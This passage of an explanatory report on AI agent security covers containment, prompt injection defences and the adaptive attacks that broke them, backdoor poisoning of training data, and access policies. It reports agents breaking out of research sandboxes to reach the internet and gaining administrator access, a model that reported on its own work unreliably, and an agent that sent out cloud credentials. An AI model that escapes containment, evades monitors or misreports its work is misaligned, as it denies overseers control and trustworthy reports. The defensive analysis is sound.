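| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Late September | It stayed within its authorisation less reliably than OpenAI wanted | GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November |

GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest example of a company withholding a finished model because of its behaviour. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI's concerns included how the model reported to users on its work. A manager would want an employee with broad access to report well on their work too.

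The September pause shows how a developer decides that its safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI set teams of agents to break out of its research environments, and the agents found unknown flaws and configuration errors that let them reach the internet. The company fixed these and resumed training. According to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company said the tests found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out a route that is difficult to exploit, or one that the monitors would notice too late. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found several other weaknesses in a pilot review. OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses that affected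 its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes when they reported on 22 October.

These were real delays, and OpenAI says they hurt its competitive position. But the company chose when to stop and when its own evidence was good enough to start again. By contrast, Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks and described the decision as independent of any security incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch.

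On 30 November, OpenAI proposed making such restraint a shared rule. Developers would agree on capability thresholds and demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building a model that crosses one. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. Common standards would let a cautious company stop without falling behind its rivals.

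The proposal depends on measuring capability. OpenAI favours using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, alongside other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements that come from step-by-step reasoning. A developer could therefore make a model much more capable without crossing a threshold set by perplexity alone. InfoCom also notes that OpenAI left open how to enforce the limits.

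### Whether containment is possible in principle

OpenAI's leaders argue that even a well-aligned system could escape human control if its abilities far exceeded human understanding. An older argument goes further and holds that no container could be guaranteed to work. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, which a journal published in 2021, base this claim on the theory of what computers can calculate. Their argument has five steps:

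1. A superintelligence could run any program that a universal Turing machine, the mathematical model of a general-purpose computer, could run.
2. Its input could be as complex as the state of the world.
3. Strict containment requires working out in advance, by simulation, whether any such program would cause harm with any such input.
4. No procedure can do this correctly in every case.
5. Strict containment is therefore impossible.

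The fourth step follows from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Someone with a perfect harm checker could take any harmless calculation and write a new program that runs it and then does something harmful. The new program would cause harm only if the calculation stops, so the checker's verdict would reveal whether the calculation stops. Since no program can determine that in every case, a perfect checker cannot exist.

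The usual reply is that the proof, though correct, applies only to a checker that must be right about every possible program. Although nobody can write a general test for whether programs stop, any programmer can prove that a loop that counts to ten will stop. Engineers can likewise restrict a system's design so that they can analyse it. They can also have the checker reject any program it cannot prove safe. It will then reject some safe programs, but the theorem does not rule out a checker that errs only in that direction.

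The third step describes real security least accurately. A reference monitor doesn't have to predict what a program will do, because it can refuse a prohibited request when the program makes it. A computer with no network connection cannot send a message over a network, whatever program it runs. The theorem does not settle whether actual sandboxes can contain capable models, which has to be tested.

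The argument is more persuasive about harm in general. A contained system is useful only if its answers reach somebody, and a monitor can control who receives an answer but can't predict everything that person will do with it. The theorem is therefore a good reason to distrust any promise that a very capable system can never cause harm, but it doesn't show that a company can't keep a particular model off the internet.

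### Whether the insider comparison excuses bad engineering

Critics object that describing a model as a cunning insider makes ordinary negligence look like an unavoidable struggle with a clever opponent. They can point to OpenAI's record in 2026. Green writes that in late May one of its teams saw an agent posting to the message board and did nothing. The company acted in early July, when the agents' traffic crashed the server, and then rebuilt the server without patching a flaw that had been public for weeks. By 19 July, agents had administrator access to a research cluster.

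DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, which carries a *New York Times* investigation, reports that two employees had warned executives months earlier that nobody was properly monitoring new models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. Discussing incidents like these, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, told an interviewer that if the experiments have become unsafe, "we have to shut the labs down". He called the proposal by Anthropic's chief executive to slow the whole field a distraction. Nvidia sells most of the chips that these developers use, so a general slowdown would cost it a lot.

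Supporters of supervision can answer that treating a model as an insider requires more of a company's engineers, because they must expect misuse of every permission they grant. The company also remains responsible, just as a bank that lets one clerk approve his own payments is responsible for its procedures even if the clerk is a thief. Ordinary good practice would not have been enough by itself, since OpenAI's agents got out through flaws that had no patch. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now runs a research nonprofit, blames both the company's "very bad security" and careless training that gave the models a tendency to behave this way.

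The objection does hold against a company that talks about insiders but neglects the routine work of supervising them. An employer that found an employee using a company server to organise unauthorised work would normally suspend their access while it investigated. OpenAI's team had comparable evidence in late May, about six weeks before the company acted.

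## Can a model keep instructions apart from data?

An agent with no harmful aims can still act like a disloyal insider if it follows instructions from strangers. Prompt injection would be a much smaller problem if models could reliably tell their instructions from the data they process. Databases and processors once had a similar weakness, which engineers largely fixed. People who want to harden the model and people who want to build defences around it disagree about whether language models can be fixed in a similar way.

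### How databases and processors do it

Programs send commands to most databases in a language called SQL. Suppose a website lets visitors look up a supplier's invoices by typing its name. Many early websites pasted text like this directly into an SQL command. The database received a single string, with nothing to mark which part the programmer had written, so a visitor who typed fragments of SQL could change the command. This attack, called SQL injection, can expose or alter an entire database.

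A prepared statement, also called a parameterised query, prevents this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately. The program first sends a command with a gap in it:

```
SELECT amount FROM invoices WHERE supplier = ?
```

The database works out what this command does before any visitor's text arrives. The program then sends the text to fill the gap, and the database compares it with the names of suppliers. If a visitor types SQL, the database doesn't have to recognise it as an attack, because it only looks for a supplier with that name and finds none.

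Processors apply a comparable rule, called W⊕X, to memory, which holds both programs and their data. Software can write to a region of memory or run code from it, but not both, so data an attacker sends cannot run as a program.

Neither method stops every attack. A prepared statement will still accept a false name. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that attackers bypassed W⊕X by making programs run pieces of their own code in a harmful order. Separation stops attackers from adding new instructions, but their data can still influence how a program uses the ones it already has.

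### The NCSC's warning

In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned developers not to expect an equivalent fix for AI. Its technical director for platforms research, David C, wrote in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that a prepared statement works because a database handles commands and values differently. A language model processes all text the same way, by predicting the next token. Developers use filters, markers and special training to try to add a distinction that the underlying technology does not make. He concluded that there is a good chance nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection.

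David C proposes thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Hardy could repair his compiler by giving it a separate ticket for each file, but David C believes no repair will stop a language model from being confused. He therefore advises designers to limit the harm a confused model can do, and to avoid using one where they can't accept the remaining risk. He also recommends a simple rule from an online discussion, that a model's privileges should drop to those of the person whose text it is processing. An assistant reading a stranger's email would then have no more access than the stranger. The person who suggested the rule acknowledged that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents", according to The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away*.

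SQL injection became known in the 1990s and peaked around 2010, when many websites relied on SQL without protecting against the attack. The Record lists Sony Pictures, LinkedIn and the Indian government among the victims. Safer defaults made the attack rare only after about a decade of breaches. David C fears that companies adding AI to most of their software will go through a similar period of breaches, but without a complete fix at the end.

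His description of how models work is correct, but we can't infer from it how often they will fail. Without a built-in division between instructions and data, nobody can guarantee that a model will keep them apart, but a well-trained model might still make very few mistakes. People have no built-in division either, and most purchasing staff would not send out a contract because an invoice contained an instruction to do so. However, an attacker can often try thousands of wordings on the same model and erase its memory after each one, which is impossible with an employee. The failure rate therefore has to be measured in tests with persistent attackers.

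### A guide, a forwarded email and an invoice

Perfect separation would also create a problem, because agents often have to follow instructions they find in data. Christodorescu and colleagues proposed testing where an instruction came from and how far it changes the task. This test gives different results for three ordinary documents.

The first is a how-to page. A user asks an agent to install an accounting program, and the agent finds the maker's installation guide on the web. The guide is data, but it is almost all instructions, so an agent that ignored all instructions in data could not do the job. The agent should follow this guide because it comes from the right source and its steps belong to the task. But a forged guide could include a harmful step that looks just as relevant.

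In the second case, a colleague forwards a customer's email with the note "Please sort this out." The customer wants a refund and copies of last year's correspondence. The colleague has authority that the customer lacks, but it isn't clear how much of the customer's message the note endorses. It probably covers the refund but may not cover the correspondence, which could mention other customers. Labelling the whole email as the colleague's would give the customer too much authority, and labelling it as external would make the agent ignore a legitimate request. A human assistant would probably ask the colleague what they meant.

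Perfect separation would stop the attack in the invoice that asks for a contract, because the supplier has no authority to request the contract and sending it is not part of paying a bill. But a dishonest sender could leave out the request and print the wrong bank account number. An agent told to pay the invoice would then send the money to the wrong account while following only its user's instructions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* acknowledges that false data can still do harm through the values an agent passes to its tools. To catch the wrong number, the company would have to compare it with the one it has on file.

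An agent therefore needs to identify instructions in data and decide which to follow. Conventional systems handle the second step with control-flow integrity, which restricts in advance which instructions a program may move to next. According to the paper, no equivalent exists for agents.

### Published defences under attack

Until 2025, researchers mostly tested defences against fixed collections of known attacks. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues instead adapted their attacks to eight defences and got past all of them, with success rates consistently above 50%.

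*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) was a larger test of 12 published defences by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations. Most of the defences had attack success rates close to zero in their original evaluations. Two of them, RPO and Circuit Breakers, were meant to stop jailbreaks, and the rest were mainly for prompt injection. The researchers used automated attackers that tried a text, revised it based on the result and tried again. They also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants.

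| Type of defence | Defences tested | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Wording or markers added to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% |
| Training on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| A separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90%, except 71% for PIGuard |
| A hidden check on the model's behaviour | Data Sentinel, MELON | Data Sentinel failed in every case; MELON failed in 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew its design |

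MetaSecAlign shows how misleading a fixed test can be. Its developers reported that 2% of attacks succeeded on AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated office work, but the adaptive attack raised this to 96% in the same setting. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human participants together succeeded in all of them.

The study measures whether attackers can break a defence, not how often criminals will. The attackers had plenty of computing power and, in some tests, saw the detector's confidence score after each attempt. The researchers also chose whichever attack they expected to work best. They warn against comparing the defences with one another, because the tests differed. But several of the researchers work for companies that rely on model-level defences, so they had little commercial reason to make such defences look bad.

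A later test reached a similar conclusion with newer models. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets from a model, across nine configurations. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that worked was ordinary application code that checked each response before it reached the user, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. But a known secret is fairly easy to check for, so the result is weaker evidence for protecting material like contracts, which an agent could summarise in new words. Progent, which enforces tool permissions outside the model, also did well in its developers' own adaptive tests. Roughly 0.5% to 4.2% of attacks succeeded, according to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026).

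### The best results of 2026

The 2025 study itself gives supporters of model-level defence part of a good reply. Nasr and colleagues note that training against a fixed set of attacks also failed for image classifiers. Generating new attacks during training did bring meaningful robustness, but only against the kinds of attack included. OpenAI now uses GPT-Red to generate new attacks while training its models, so MetaSecAlign's failure is weak evidence about those models.

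The figures have improved. VentureBeat reported that when Claude Opus 4.6 operated a computer without added safeguards, attackers broke through within 200 attempts in 78.6% of cases, which would match 11 failures in 14 scenarios. In Anthropic's July tests, Opus 4.8 failed in seven of 14 scenarios and Opus 5 in one. If the scenarios and the attacker's strength stayed the same, this is rapid progress within half a year.

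Progress has been uneven across companies. On the Gray Swan benchmark, the most robust model from a company other than Anthropic was Meta's Muse Spark. In the figures Schneier quotes, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded against it 16.5% of the time, more than eight times the rate for Anthropic's Opus 5. Training seems to matter more than general ability. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found only a weak and statistically insignificant link between a model's score on a hard science test and its resistance to attack.

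Their paper reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. An attack generally counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, at rates from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could read the whole conversation before writing an attack, which real attackers usually can't, but each attack had only one turn to work.

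By autumn 2026, recent Gemini models and some Claude models failed on less than 1% of attacks carried over from this competition. To test whether this meant the problem was solved, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind had 16 cooperating AI agents attack several models in 100 simulated scenarios (*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, 2026). The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which the defending model resisted every attempt.

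| Defending model | 150 attempts by Gemini 3.8 Flash | 150 attempts by Gemini 4 Argon | Up to 320 attempts by Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 11% | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 7% | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 7% | 1% | 1% |

Argon looked completely secure until the researchers used a stronger attacker. A model's robustness score can therefore go out of date even if nobody changes the model.

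Kurakin and colleagues made the test harder for the Gemini models by turning off their safety classifiers and other defences outside the model, and by choosing mostly harmless actions as the attacker's goals, such as recording a health measurement while the user was booking a lesson. A model that would refuse to leak a password may still carry out an action like this. The researchers chose such goals to measure whether a model follows stray instructions at all, separately from whether it recognises danger. They add that an attacker can combine steps that each look harmless into a harmful act.

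The researchers also attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash on AgentDojo with Google's standard defences switched on. A weaker attacker succeeded in six of 80 scenarios within 25 attempts. The model did far better than in the main test, but the tasks, goals, attacker and number of attempts all differed, so the improvement can't be credited to the defences alone. The researchers did not test any OpenAI or Anthropic models. The Decoder notes that OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

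### Why a 1% failure rate is not small

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model follows instructions planted in data 1% of the time, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Cutting the failure rate to 0.1% reduces this chance to about 10%, but 1,000 attempts bring it back to about 63%. An attacker who can send emails or publish web pages automatically can make many attempts with little effort.

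Real attempts are not independent, so measured results differ from the formula's predictions. The table compares the two, using figures from Anthropic's July system card, VentureBeat and The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

| Model and test | Success at one attempt | Number of attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
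| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer | 17.8% | 200 | Nearly 100% | 78.6% |

The formula overestimates the risk in every row, probably because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. In an extreme case, a model might always fail in one scenario out of 100 and never in the rest. Its average failure rate would be 1%, but 100 attempts at a single randomly chosen scenario would still have only a 1% chance of succeeding even once. However, attackers don't choose scenarios at random, and once they find the weak one, they can use it every time.

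Treating attempts as independent also ignores the fact that attackers learn. In the public competition, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, so participants did not run out of ways to succeed. The success rate jumped against some models, possibly because someone had found an approach that others could reuse. One family of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

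An attacker can also practise on one system and then attack another. Dziemian and colleagues tried 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 on the other models, and between 44% and 81% succeeded, depending on the model. Limiting repeated attempts would not help against such an attack, because the victim would receive it as a first attempt. Practising on a weak model is much less useful, as none of the sampled attacks that had beaten the openly available Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. But anyone who can open an account with the provider can practise on a commercial model directly.

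Attackers who practise on the victim's own system leave traces, so David C advises companies to log failed tool calls, which may reveal an attack before it succeeds. For a single company, the number of attempts an attacker can make unnoticed may matter as much as each attempt's chance of success.

### Instructions planted in training data

So far the hostile text has reached the agent while it was working, but an attacker could also plant text in a model's training data. Developers collect much of this data from the public web, where almost anyone can publish. The attacker may want to create a backdoor, which is unwanted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. Ordinary tests can therefore miss it.

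Earlier research assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the training data to poison a model. This made large models seem safer, because 0.1% of a huge dataset is a lot of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger.

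One hundred documents did not work, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text, or about 420,000 tokens out of 260 billion. Under the old assumption of 0.1%, an attacker would have needed 260 million tokens.

The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later and smaller stage of training that shapes how a model responds. They planted fine-tuning examples that taught a model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The number of planted examples largely determined the attack's success, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

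These results don't show that 250 web pages could corrupt a model like Claude or GPT. The backdoors were simple, and the largest model was small by current standards. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training would survive later safety training. In one experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor. Developers also have the advantage of acting after the attacker has committed to a text, when they can filter the data and examine the finished model.

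Poisoned training data can still undermine any defence that depends on training, including a separate guard model. Marking untrusted text in the context window would not remove a backdoor, because it is in the model's weights. A planning model with a backdoor would get past CaMeL's labels just as a planner with harmful aims would, though fixed limits on the agent's tools would still apply.

### What would settle the dispute

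A proof that a model keeps instructions apart from data would be the clearest evidence for model-level defence. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls for a precise definition of separation and a practical model that provably satisfies it while still adapting to new information. Such a model would refute the NCSC's prediction. It would also have to handle tasks like the one with the installation guide.

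Testing can't provide the same certainty. Nasr and colleagues point out that passing a good test shows only that the test failed to break the defence. Low failure rates would still be persuasive if independent attackers knew the design, had large budgets and used the most capable models available. The rates would also have to stay low as attempts increased and as attackers improved. The failure rate of Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust model in the Google DeepMind study, did not stay low in either case, although the model was running without its usual outside defences.

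A public contest under way in November 2026 comes closer to the right conditions. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the three-week event, run by Gray Swan, which offers large prizes for prompt injections against production agents, including the software around the model. If skilled attackers fail, supporters of model-level defence will have their best evidence yet for the current generation of agents. The test would still need repeating when more capable attacking models appear.

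## Can an agent's authority be limited when its task is open-ended?

When a model follows a stranger's instruction, the damage depends on what its agent has permission to do. An assistant that can only read invoices cannot send anyone a contract. Least privilege, which means giving an agent only the permissions its task requires, limits the harm from attacks that training fails to stop, from mistakes, and from models that misbehave unprompted. But it is hard to know which permissions an agent needs when users can ask it to do almost anything.

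### Why a phone app is easier

A torch app only has to switch on a phone's light, so its developer can choose its permissions in advance. No developer defines an agent's task in advance, so Christodorescu and colleagues point out that only the user who typed the request can set the policy, and that user may know nothing about security. An agent typically has access to all its tools, whether or not the current task needs them. Providers advise users to switch tools on only when needed, which is a manual form of least privilege.

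The list of possible actions isn't fixed either. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that an agent can combine tools as it works and open any web address. Many agents can also install add-ons called "skills", which look like apps but are mostly written descriptions of how to reach a goal. Pirch and colleagues explain that the model chooses the tool calls at run time, so one skill can lead to different actions depending on the model, the task and the surrounding text. Skills therefore don't narrow the list much, and a reviewer learns less from reading a skill than from reading an app's code.

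The access an agent needs also changes during a task. Suppose an employee asks the purchasing assistant to sort out a late delivery. It starts by reading the supplier's mail, then needs the penalty clause in the contract, then the carrier's tracking page, and finally a way to message the warehouse. Only the first was obvious from the request. If the company grants all four at the start, every task gets broad access, but if it grants only the first, the assistant can't finish the task.

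### Translating one sentence

A company might tell the assistant, "Do not share sensitive data." To enforce this outside the model, someone has to turn it into rules that software can apply. Researchers often use Cedar, an open-source policy language from Amazon Web Services. A Cedar policy consists of permit and forbid rules. Cedar refuses any request that no rule permits, and a forbid rule overrides a permit. A first attempt might look like this:

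```
permit (principal == Agent::"purchasing",
        action == Action::"sendMail", resource);

forbid (principal == Agent::"purchasing",
        action == Action::"sendMail", resource)
when { resource.hasConfidentialFile &&
       !resource.recipientIsEmployee };
```

The assistant may send mail, except when a message carries a file labelled confidential to somebody outside the company. Comparing the rules with what the company presumably meant turns up several problems:

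| What the assistant tries to do | What the rules do | What the company wants |
|---|---|---|
| Send a stranger a contract that nobody labelled | Allow it | Block it |
| Type a contract's prices into the body of a message | Allow it | Block it |
| Send a supplier a copy of its own contract | Block it | Allow it |
| Send the salary list to a colleague in another department | Allow it | Block it |
| Send an outsider a link to a confidential contract | Allow it, because the message carries no file | Block it |
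| Send two harmless-looking messages that together reveal a bid | Allow both | Probably block the second |

Most of these problems have a remedy. A list of permitted readers for each document would deal with the supplier's copy and the salary list, information-flow labels could track the prices into the message, and a further rule could cover links. But each remedy requires someone to record facts that the original sentence doesn't contain.

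The two messages are harder to handle. Cedar evaluates each request separately and keeps no record of earlier ones, so a rule about a sequence needs another component to supply the history. Even with the history, the correct decision may depend on whether the bidding has closed.

Before writing better rules, someone has to settle what the company's words refer to, such as which files are "sensitive" and which sites are "trusted". *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this grounding. Without it, there is no definite answer to whether the rules match those words.

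### Having a model write the rules

Nobody can write rules like these by hand for every task, so several research groups use language models to draft them and ordinary software to enforce them.

In *DRIFT* (2025), a model uses the user's request to split the task into steps, list the fewest tool calls that would complete them, and write a checklist of acceptable values for each call. This suits a routine job such as forwarding invoice details to the accounts department. For a task like the late delivery, any list made in advance will be incomplete, so the system also needs a way to decide when to extend it.

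Other systems work from an organisation's written policies. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) describes one in which a model translates an agent's instructions, tool descriptions and policy documents into Cedar, a language for writing access rules. Conventional software checks the draft for bad syntax, contradictions and rules that can never apply. A second model judges whether the draft means the same as the original text, and the first model revises the draft using the results of both checks.

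Mondl and colleagues tested automatic coding on 88 safety rules for an agent that handles medical records. Another team had coded 23 of the rules by hand, and the automatic version covered more. Mondl and colleagues then replayed recorded agent runs through their policy. It blocked 42 of the 49 runs in which someone had tried to manipulate an agent that already had the hand-coded protections.

The results for ordinary tasks are less encouraging. With the same protections in place, the policy blocked 85 of the 86 recorded runs of harmless tasks in which the agent tried to change a record. The rules that fired most often required the agent to restate the patient's identity and obtain confirmation before writing anything. An agent working under the policy could learn to do both, which a recording can't, so the policy might block far fewer harmless tasks in practice. But the researchers measured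 how much of the policy they could enforce, not whether the agent could still do its job, so a rule that refused every change would have scored about as well. They warn that developers tend to switch off protection that is too strict.

*Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) reports tests on 372 access-control statements and concludes that the main difficulty is interpreting the language reliably and validating the result. Writing valid code seems to be easier. Errors of interpretation are also hard to find afterwards. *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) compares them with memory errors, which can crash a program, so a tester can notice them without knowing what the program is for. A rule that lets one user read another's records is an error only if somebody meant to prevent that, so a tester has to know what was intended.

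### Proving that the rules match the intent

Formal verification can prove that a policy has a stated property for every possible request. In *VeriGuard* (2025), a system derives both a policy and a set of constraints from the same written request, then verifies that the policy satisfies the constraints. *ActGov* (2026) describes a solver that looks for any way an updated policy could violate security properties fixed beforehand. The update takes effect only if the solver finds none.

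Both proofs start from a formal statement, but neither shows that the statement captures what the person wanted. If a model misreads the request while writing the constraints, a policy with the same misreading will satisfy them.

AutoCedar, the system that Vatsa and colleagues built, puts a reviewer at this point:

1. A model reads the requirements and proposes a vocabulary of users, actions and attributes.
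2. It translates each requirement into a short condition. A reviewer, who may be a person or another model, compares a plain-English version with the source sentence and approves or rejects it.
3. Software combines the approved conditions into floors, which are requests the policy must allow, and ceilings, which limit what it may allow.
4. A model writes the full policy. A verifier checks it against the floors and ceilings and returns a specific counterexample if it fails, and the model tries again.

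If P is the set of requests that the policy permits, L the set covered by the floors and U the set inside the ceilings, the verifier checks that

L ⊆ P ⊆ U

For the purchasing assistant, L might include sending a supplier its own contract, while U excludes sending a contract to anyone who isn't a party to it. The requirements leave open any request that is in U but not in L.

The second step still depends on careful reading. In an example about a musician sharing an album, one requirement is "Band members may download any track." A system could record "band member" as a role that users have, which would let a member of any band download the album. The correct condition is membership of the band that made the album. No later check can detect the mistake, so the reviewer has to catch it while approving the vocabulary.

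AutoCedar produced a policy equivalent to the known correct one for 178 of 200 requirements (89%), compared with 132 (66%) when the same model wrote the policy directly. It returned nothing for three requirements, and for the other 19 it returned a policy that passed its checks but still differed from the correct one. A model wrote the requirements from structured specifications, so they were probably tidier than most companies' rules.

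*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls the full goal mutual entailment. The sentence N and the policy P should agree on every request r in every state s that the system can reach:

N allows r in s ⇔ P permits r in s

Software can work out what the policy P does, but an ambiguous sentence doesn't settle every case, and any automatic interpretation of it can be wrong. The paper therefore lists as an open problem how to build translators with a proven bound on how far the policy can depart from the sentence.

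Review also takes time. A company can check standing rules condition by condition, but an employee who gives an assistant 20 tasks a day won't check the rules for each task that way. *ActGov* suggests a way to divide the work. One layer of its policy limits the agent to the minimum tools and resources the user's task needs. Another holds rules that apply to every task, such as a ban on outgoing network actions that derive from injected content. People can review these fixed rules carefully. As long as the task layer can only restrict the agent further, a mistake in that layer may interrupt the work or leave the agent with more access than it needs, but it cannot take the agent past the fixed limits.

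### Whose authority the agent uses

Access rules apply to an identity, and a company can give an agent one in several ways. Suppose an employee called Dana uses the purchasing assistant, and a contract leaks. What an auditor can learn depends on how the assistant logged in:

| How the assistant logs in | What an auditor can see | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Dana's own credentials | Dana's account sent the contract | Whether Dana or the assistant did it |
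| A separate account | The assistant sent the contract | Which employee it was working for, if several share it |
| A short-lived token that records the delegation | The assistant sent it on Dana's behalf, with certain permissions that expired at a certain time | Why it did so, and whether Dana wanted this |

Letting the assistant use Dana's credentials is simplest, but it gives the assistant all of her access, and the company can't shut the assistant out without also shutting out Dana. With a separate account, the company can shut out the assistant alone. But if the whole department shares that account, it needs enough access to serve everyone, and one employee may be able to obtain files through it that only another is allowed to read, which is Hardy's confused deputy problem again.

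A delegation token can be limited to the permissions for one session. Anthropic uses a version of this in Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the user's credentials stay in the computer's password store, outside Cowork's virtual machine. The virtual machine gets a token with reduced permissions for that session, and the token can be revoked without affecting the user's account. Anthropic has not settled whether agents in general should have their own identities or inherit their users' permissions, and thinks the answer may be a mix of the two.

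None of these records would explain the invoice attack. With a token, the log would correctly show that Dana had delegated access to her mail and that the assistant had stayed within it. An accurate record can also be unhelpful when the instruction does come from the user. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a harmful prompt that looked like routine work. The agent sent cloud credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 repeats. An auditor would have found that the employee gave the instruction and that the agent used the employee's access to carry it out.

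NIST began work on these questions in February 2026. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a project to show how existing standards could apply to agents in companies. These standards include OAuth, which issues tokens that grant limited access, SPIFFE, which gives running programs cryptographic identities, and SCIM, which creates and removes accounts across many systems. The project would also track where an agent's prompts and data came from, which was missing from the invoice case.

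Their paper consists mostly of questions. They ask how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict an agent's actions, how an agent could prove its authority for a particular action or convey its intent, and how to trace an action back to a human's authorisation. They also ask what should happen when an agent combines data from several sources, since a user with access to each source may have no right to the combined result. The first phase excludes agents from untrusted outside sources, so it wouldn't help a company whose suppliers send their own agents.

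The paper drew more than 600 formal responses. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a 10 November conference session by one of the paper's writers, still calls the demonstration project "planned". Booth and colleagues intend the project to end with a practice guide based on working examples.

### Asking the user

When the assistant discovers that it needs the penalty clause, someone has to decide whether to extend its access. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* rules out letting anything the agent reads authorize the extension, because an attacker could then widen the agent's permissions by planting text for it to read. The user is the obvious person to ask, because they know more about the task than whoever wrote the policy.

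The most detailed figures on permission requests come from Anthropic, which has a product to promote. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. By August 2026, Anthropic put the figure at 97%. A perfectly careful user would approve 97% of prompts if 97% of them were harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness.

Anthropic tested whether people refuse dangerous permission prompts by hiring 1,053 paid testers for what they thought was a coding study. At some point in each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue could explain the decline, but it may also be that people who click quickly reached more prompts. The testers were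 not working on their own projects, so a programmer protecting a company's database might refuse more often.

Many users do little to limit an agent's authority. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written rules letting some commands run without approval. Many of these rules allowed any program in a given language to run, which in practice lets the agent do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks off.

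Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented, but only 3% of individual permission requests. They may have rejected many of the plans because the work was poor, not because it was dangerous, but the difference suggests that people pay attention when they understand the question and don't get it every minute. Dana can judge whether a supplier should receive a contract, but probably not whether a line of shell commands is safe. Anthropic concluded that users of Claude Cowork shouldn't have to judge such commands, and it prefers an absolute boundary set by administrators. Boundaries can also reduce the number of permission requests, which fell by 84% when Anthropic put Claude Code in a sandbox that permits routine work inside the project.

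### Letting a model approve

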